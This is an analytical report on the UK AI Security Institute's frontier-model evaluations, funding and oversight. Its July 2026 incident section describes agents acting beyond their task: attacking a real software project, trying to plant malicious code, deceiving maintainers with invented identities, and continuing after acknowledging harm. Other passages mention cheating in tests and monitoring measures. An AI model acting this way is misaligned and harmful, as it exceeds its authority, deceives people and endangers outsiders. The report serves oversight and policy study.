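The first three findings were out of date within about five months. The fourth still describes the two models, but hours of expert effort are a less useful measure of safeguards when software can carry out the attacks. The last finding has held up, although the newer figure covers only hacking.

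The report's chapter on loss of control focused on self-replication and on models that deliberately do badly in tests. In the 2026 incidents, agents instead attacked outside organisations during cyber exercises. Evaluators cannot use trend lines to predict behaviour that nobody has started to measure.

The institute promised regular editions, but its list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no second edition. It updated individual findings separately, on cyber horizons in May and open models in July. These updates reached readers sooner than an annual report would have, but a minister reading the December 2025 edition would still find the older estimate that cyber horizons double every eight months.

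### What the trend lines predicted

The institute wrote that its report "should not be read as a forecast", but the UK government said in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* that the report would inform policy and help the country stay ahead of fast-changing risks. Officials would struggle to use a trend to stay ahead of risks without assuming something about where it leads.

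The trend lines were far too low as forecasts for 2026, though they correctly pointed upward. Over the six months from November 2025, horizons would have grown by a factor of 1.7 at the first rate and 2.4 at the second. Instead, two models reached the top of the suite. The report had called its eight-month doubling time an "estimated upper bound", so readers could expect progress to be at least that fast, but couldn't tell how much faster it would be.

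Others had trouble with the same kind of evidence. *Time Horizon 1.1* prompted an online analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, which estimated progress at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The cyber results that spring showed no slowdown.

The institute could have given the public a better forecast by publishing its February estimate sooner. It kept the estimate internal until May, by which time the two models had already outpaced it. For about three months, outsiders were planning with the institute's earlier estimate of the doubling time, which was nearly twice as long as the new one.

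Trend lines mainly recorded the progress of 2026, but they were also useful in practice. Because the institute had kept its tasks and token limit fixed, it could tell within weeks that the new models departed from the earlier trend. The trends also gave evaluators good reason to build harder tests, but did not reliably show how hard to make them. By October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems.

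An institute could make its next forecast easier to check by publishing the earliest and latest dates it expects each test suite to become too easy, based on the fastest and slowest plausible rates of progress. If a suite becomes too easy before the earlier date, outsiders will know that the institute underestimated the rate of progress and that its plans for new tests are too slow.

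## Responding to findings and reorganising the institute

An evaluation protects people only if someone acts on it, and an AI safety institute can rarely act alone. The British institute has no power to delay a release or order a fix, but it can inform those who do, and it can reorganise its own work when models change. In the summer of 2026 it had to do both at once, because dangerous behaviour turned up in one of its own tests.

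### Who hears about a finding

The AI Security Institute describes three routes to impact in its research agenda. Under "state awareness", staff brief British policymakers, the US government and national security partners, and keep in touch with other institutes. Under "international protocols", they turn findings into best practice and standards that developers and other governments might adopt. As an "independent technical partner to labs", they tell developers about dangerous abilities and weak safeguards and suggest remedies.

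Developers can respond fastest, since an engineer may be able to change a filter within days, but each company can fix only its own models. The institute tests, for example, whether models will help with crimes. Staff send a model a large set of requests, many of them reworded versions of one another. A language model then sorts the answers into refusals, weak answers and substantial help, and the institute tells the developer where its refusal training has gaps. The early tests used only text and single questions, and they measured whether the model complied, not whether its help would have been useful to a criminal.

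Standards reach many companies at once but take longer to agree. On 22 September 2026 Andy Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Three weeks later AISI explained how it would contribute, saying it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It hoped to work with them to establish good practice that might later inform formal technical standards.

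American agencies moved faster. On 16 October the US institute, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies ask for reports of near misses and advise operators to give agents only the access a task needs, plan how to shut them down, and restart work only when senior leaders accept the risk. The guidance appeared within three months of the summer's incidents, whereas the ten-member international network took 20 months to complete its first document. A single government has fewer people to persuade, but foreign developers have less reason to follow its advice.

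The public sees only part of what the institute learns, because the details of some of its work are secret. When the institute had published only two detailed evaluations, Raconteur reported that it had also tested 22 models without naming them. The institute made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards or make models do forbidden tasks. It found every model vulnerable and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or roughly one for every 29 attempts.

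Naming the weakest models would help attackers choose targets, and a developer that expected bad publicity might stop cooperating. But when results are anonymous, a hospital can't use them to decide which chatbot to buy, and a developer with poor safeguards doesn't lose customers because of them.

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software have long told its maker, allowed time for a repair, and then published the details. In September 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. It suits faults that the developer can repair, but it works less well for a general ability, such as skill in designing toxins, because the developer may have nothing to repair and publication would still help an attacker.

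### Findings that changed something

The clearest recent effect was on official guidance. When the UK institute published its Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, Peter Haigh, the National Cyber Security Centre's deputy chief technology officer, published a companion post that told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security reported. The centre had helped review the security design of the test network, so its staff already knew what the test measured and could interpret the result without a long handover.

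Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports Haigh's advice that organisations should disconnect services that don't need the internet, repair weaknesses within hours instead of days, take systems they can't patch offline, and practise recovering from an attack. He acknowledged that none of this was new but said it had become more urgent. To learn whether the finding made anyone safer, the government would have to compare how quickly organisations repaired their systems before and after the advice.

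Findings are easiest to act on when they identify a specific fault that one party is responsible for fixing. OpenAI, for example, reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and that OpenAI's engineers had fixed them within one business day.

The evidence for broader improvements is weaker. The UK government claims that the British institute's work "strengthens safeguards in real systems". The institute's own measurements fit this claim, since experts took much longer to defeat a later model's biological safeguards than an earlier one's. But the developer might have made the same improvements without the institute's help.

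Releases that were delayed or stopped because of an institute's finding are much harder to find. The UK institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published its finding about unrequested supply-chain attacks only on 28 September, when customers already had the model. OpenAI may have thought the filters on the public version were enough. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company received the finding too late, judged it unimportant or had already dealt with it.

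Other government officials have stronger powers than the institutes. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to suspend access (Kumari, 2026: *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). By 30 June the government had lifted the restrictions. A limited group of approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic could release Fable 5 more widely. The stated reason was national security, not a published test by the US institute.

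A company's announcement may also influence a government more than an institute's measurements do. Cybersecurity Dive traces the Trump administration's renewed interest in testing to Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly. The administration had scrapped security reviews as too burdensome, but then arranged voluntary ones and considered making them mandatory. The UK institute had published its charts of rising cyber ability four months before Anthropic's announcement. A company that declines to sell a product gives up revenue, which makes its warning easier to believe.

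Even a correct warning may not protect a particular system. On 27 May 2026 Australia's Home Affairs department warned 104 government bodies that frontier AI was shortening the time available to fix vulnerabilities. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) describes a breach of Medicare statistics weeks later, for which OpenAI eventually apologised. The warning came from a ministry instead of an institute, and some recipients may have used it well. By October the government wanted a law requiring AI companies to report rogue-agent incidents to the affected organisations and to the country's signals intelligence agency.

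Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also wanted more done about unauthorised activity by agents, Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. Six days after that report, the government tabled its amendment on such incidents. In both countries, ministers turned to legislation after agents had reached real systems.

An institute could keep a public register of its findings to show how well its reporting routes work. Each entry would give the date the institute reported the finding, the kind of recipient, the reply and any action that followed. For secret findings, it could publish only the number of cases and the median time to a response. If there were many findings but few replies, the problem would lie with the recipients. If replies were quick but came after the model's release, the institute would need earlier access or faster tests.

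### Money, staff and computers

Britain initially gave the institute's predecessor £100 million. AISI now reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The government promised an additional £120 million in October 2026, almost two years of that budget. The US institute had $10 million for 2024–25, less than an eighth of the current British figure. The two figures come from different years, and the American institute uses specialists on other agencies' payrolls, so the real gap in capacity is probably smaller.

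The institute's staff grew fastest at the start. According to AISI, the responsible British department had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth, later the institute's chair, arrived in June 2023. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Its technical staff tripled in about two and a half years, while the length of cyber tasks that models could do doubled every few months. No government can hire at that rate for long, so an institute has to keep up mainly by automating its tests and moving people between projects.

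An institute can buy more model runs or computing time immediately, but other things take longer. Zero Energy took five months to build, and a specialist may need a security clearance before working with secret material. An institute that learned its budget one year at a time would struggle to start such projects. Long-term commitments therefore help, even though they seem to make an organisation less flexible.

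Institutes fill some gaps with borrowed experts. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to exchange staff as well as share tests and models. Chris Summerfield, a research director at the UK institute, also leads a laboratory at Oxford University. These arrangements bring in knowledge without a long search for a permanent employee, but the experts divide their time and may leave when their home organisation needs them.

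The UK institute also has priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It can use these machines to test open-weight models, do the further training that elicitation sometimes requires, and research safeguards. They are of limited use for testing closed models, which normally run on the developers' computers. Without priority, the institute might still be queuing behind universities when a new open model spreads.

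A change of director can also slow or redirect an institute's work. The US institute changed directors in 2026. Adam Beaumont was still director of the British institute in late December 2025, and Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. A new director can drop an outdated project that a predecessor defended, but developers and foreign partners may wait to see what the new director wants.

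Neither institute was created by statute, so ministers can change its tasks without waiting for legislators, as both governments did in 2025. They can weaken it just as easily. In June 2026 the White House gave other agencies the leading roles in its new testing framework, although the US institute already had agreements with five developers. A law could protect an institute's existence, its funding for several years and its right to publish, while still letting the director choose which risks to work on. This would slow the institute only a little, because rapid changes in models affect which risks it should work on much more than whether it is needed.

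### Ties with the companies

The UK institute gained expertise quickly by recruiting people from the industry it examines. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its research director, Pawan Mudigonda, worked at Google DeepMind. Its chair and director have both been technology investors. The institute has also partnered with companies, including through a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026. It describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged" and says it supports their decisions on safety.

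These ties could make the institute less independent without anyone behaving dishonestly. Staff who learned the field at a company may share its view of which dangers are realistic. Someone who hopes to return to industry has a reason not to make enemies there. An institute that depends on voluntary access might phrase a finding gently, or leave it unpublished, to make sure it receives the next model.

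The usual reply is that outsiders would be independent but ineffective. An evaluator who has never worked with a frontier model may not notice when a missing tool or a badly written prompt makes the model look less capable than it is, and training one takes time that defenders may not have. Universities can supply some of the expertise, as Summerfield's Oxford laboratory shows, but they seldom have experience of running the largest systems.

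The institute's publications also give some evidence of independence. It named all five models that broke the rules of its cyber tests, and it published the unfavourable result about GPT-6 Astra while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation. The companies are unlikely to have welcomed either disclosure. But outsiders see only what the institute publishes, so they may not be able to tell whether it has left out findings under pressure from companies.

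Dependence on access seems the more serious problem. An institute can ask a former OpenAI employee to stay out of decisions about OpenAI and can publish its staff's financial interests, but it can't replace a model that a developer declines to share, as happened with Mythos 5.1. It would help to let developers correct factual errors in a draft but not block its publication, as long as the institute disclosed every change they requested. Only a legal right of access would remove the pressure altogether.

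The US institute has brought in Scale AI to do some of its testing. When Scale AI announced that it would be the institute's first independent model evaluator, it argued that governments would otherwise have to build a costly testing operation of their own. The partnership was slow to produce its first test, DualChem. The partnership began in February 2025, and the test appeared more than a year and a half later, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

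DualChem has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models mostly answered the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. The questions are private, but the company that wrote them also offers its testing to developers. The US institute should check a sample of the results itself, since an error or a conflict of interest at Scale would otherwise carry over into the government's findings.

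### The July 2026 testing incident

In late July 2026 the UK institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. Staff gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, because a capable attacker would have similar freedom. Both choices were common in the field.

On the morning of 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had acted against a real software project. They declared a security incident, stopped related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

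A full review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to deceive the people responsible for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that harm had sometimes been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

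| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% Wilson interval | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 11–35% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 1–15% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–8% | 0 |

The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty because they treat the runs as independent when they were not. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so one bad run could make others more likely. Most of the actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent. For both reasons, the result is much better evidence that this behaviour can happen than of how often it happens.

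The agents were pursuing the task they had been given. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it had no permitted way to succeed, though similar behaviour also occurred with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those earlier models, and admitted it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

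The institute had some warning from its own work. In March it published a test of whether agents could break out of a sandbox, and in early July it used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its research platform. These precautions addressed a different danger, since the agents in the incident used a connection that staff had left open rather than breaking out. The study of cheating was more relevant. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, the institute reported that every model in that study had tried forbidden or out-of-scope actions in its cyber tests. That finding should have prompted a review of any test with open internet access. Few organisations could rewrite their procedures in four days, but staff had the results before publication.

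### Pause and resumption

The institute published its account in August, after notifying GitHub, which hosted the project, and working with it to remove what the agents had left behind. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that the first phase of repairs was complete and that most evaluation work could resume that week.

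| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Unsanctioned actions begin | −3 |
| 28 July | Security alert, and containment within an hour | 0 |
| August | Public report; highest-risk cyber evaluations on hold | – |
| 28 September | Institute publishes its simulated test of GPT-6 Astra | 62 |
| 1 October | Institute announces that most work can resume | 65 |
| 23 October | Institute publishes a study of why the agent acted as it did | 87 |
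| 1 December | Institute publishes its Zero Energy results | 126 |

Before resuming, the institute made three changes. Staff must now justify internet access for each cyber test and limit it to what the test needs. New real-time monitoring can block actions outside an evaluation's scope. The institute also redesigned its tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and planned extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. Several teams worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

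Staff also searched old records for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) reports that they had searched about 40,000 transcripts so far. The search matters because the institute had used the same permissive settings before. According to the August report, the institute also intended to arrange an outside review by METR. This would be a useful check, because the institute had otherwise investigated its own failure with help from the companies whose models were involved.

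The October study looked at why Mythos 5 had continued attacking. Researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it proceed or asked whether proceeding would be harmful. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the attack rate did not fall. The model often agreed that the attack would cause harm and went ahead anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

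In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is the chance of an attack once the model had reached that point, so it doesn't conflict with the much lower share of original runs in which the model attacked. For evaluators, this means that a clearer instruction might not have stopped the model, whereas a restricted connection would have.

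The institute's pause lasted about nine weeks. Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cyber evaluations on 30 July, paused external tests of unreleased models for "several weeks", and had resumed them by 31 August, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The comparison is rough because the faults were different and Anthropic had more people available. It moved about 150 product engineers to security work, which may be more than the institute's entire technical staff.

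### What the pause cost

If the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can do kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would have grown by more than a third between the alert and the announcement of 1 October. Earlier in the year, the institute had published cyber evaluations every month or two, but its list of publications, which runs to late October, includes no evaluation of a model's cyber abilities after the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. The Zero Energy results appeared more than four months after that assessment.

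The pause can't explain the whole gap, because the institute also lacked early access to Mythos 5.1 and, as ITPro reported, possibly to other new American models. It was running new and harder tests, which take longer, and it may have told the government things it did not publish.

GPT-6 Astra gives the best indication of how much late publication harms defenders, because the institute had access to the model before release. It published the model's Zero Energy results nearly three months after release, compared with about a week for its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April. If a comparable open-weight model follows in four to seven months, a three-month delay takes up about two-fifths to three-quarters of the time defenders have to prepare. The delay would have mattered less to defenders who had received private warnings.

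Still, the institute continued some testing. It released its study of GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks three days before announcing the resumption. That test was a simulation, which is less realistic than a test with an open connection, but an institute can run simulations when its most realistic tests are unsafe.

The institute reacted to the alert within minutes and took an hour to contain the agents, which had acted unnoticed for three days. It was slowest to reconsider an old assumption about what models would do with internet access, so the incident does not show that fast testing is reckless. Automated tests make this mistake more likely, because staff can run a familiar setup on a new model without discussing it again. Reviewing the setup briefly before testing each new frontier model, and making a named person responsible for approving internet access, would add perhaps a day to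 an evaluation. Live monitoring takes more work, since staff have to deal with false alarms, but it lets them stop one run without suspending a whole programme.

An outsider could judge whether the repairs worked by checking how long unsanctioned actions went undetected and for how many frontier releases the institute published no cyber result within a month. If detection became faster only because the institute tested fewer models, the number of releases without a timely result would rise.
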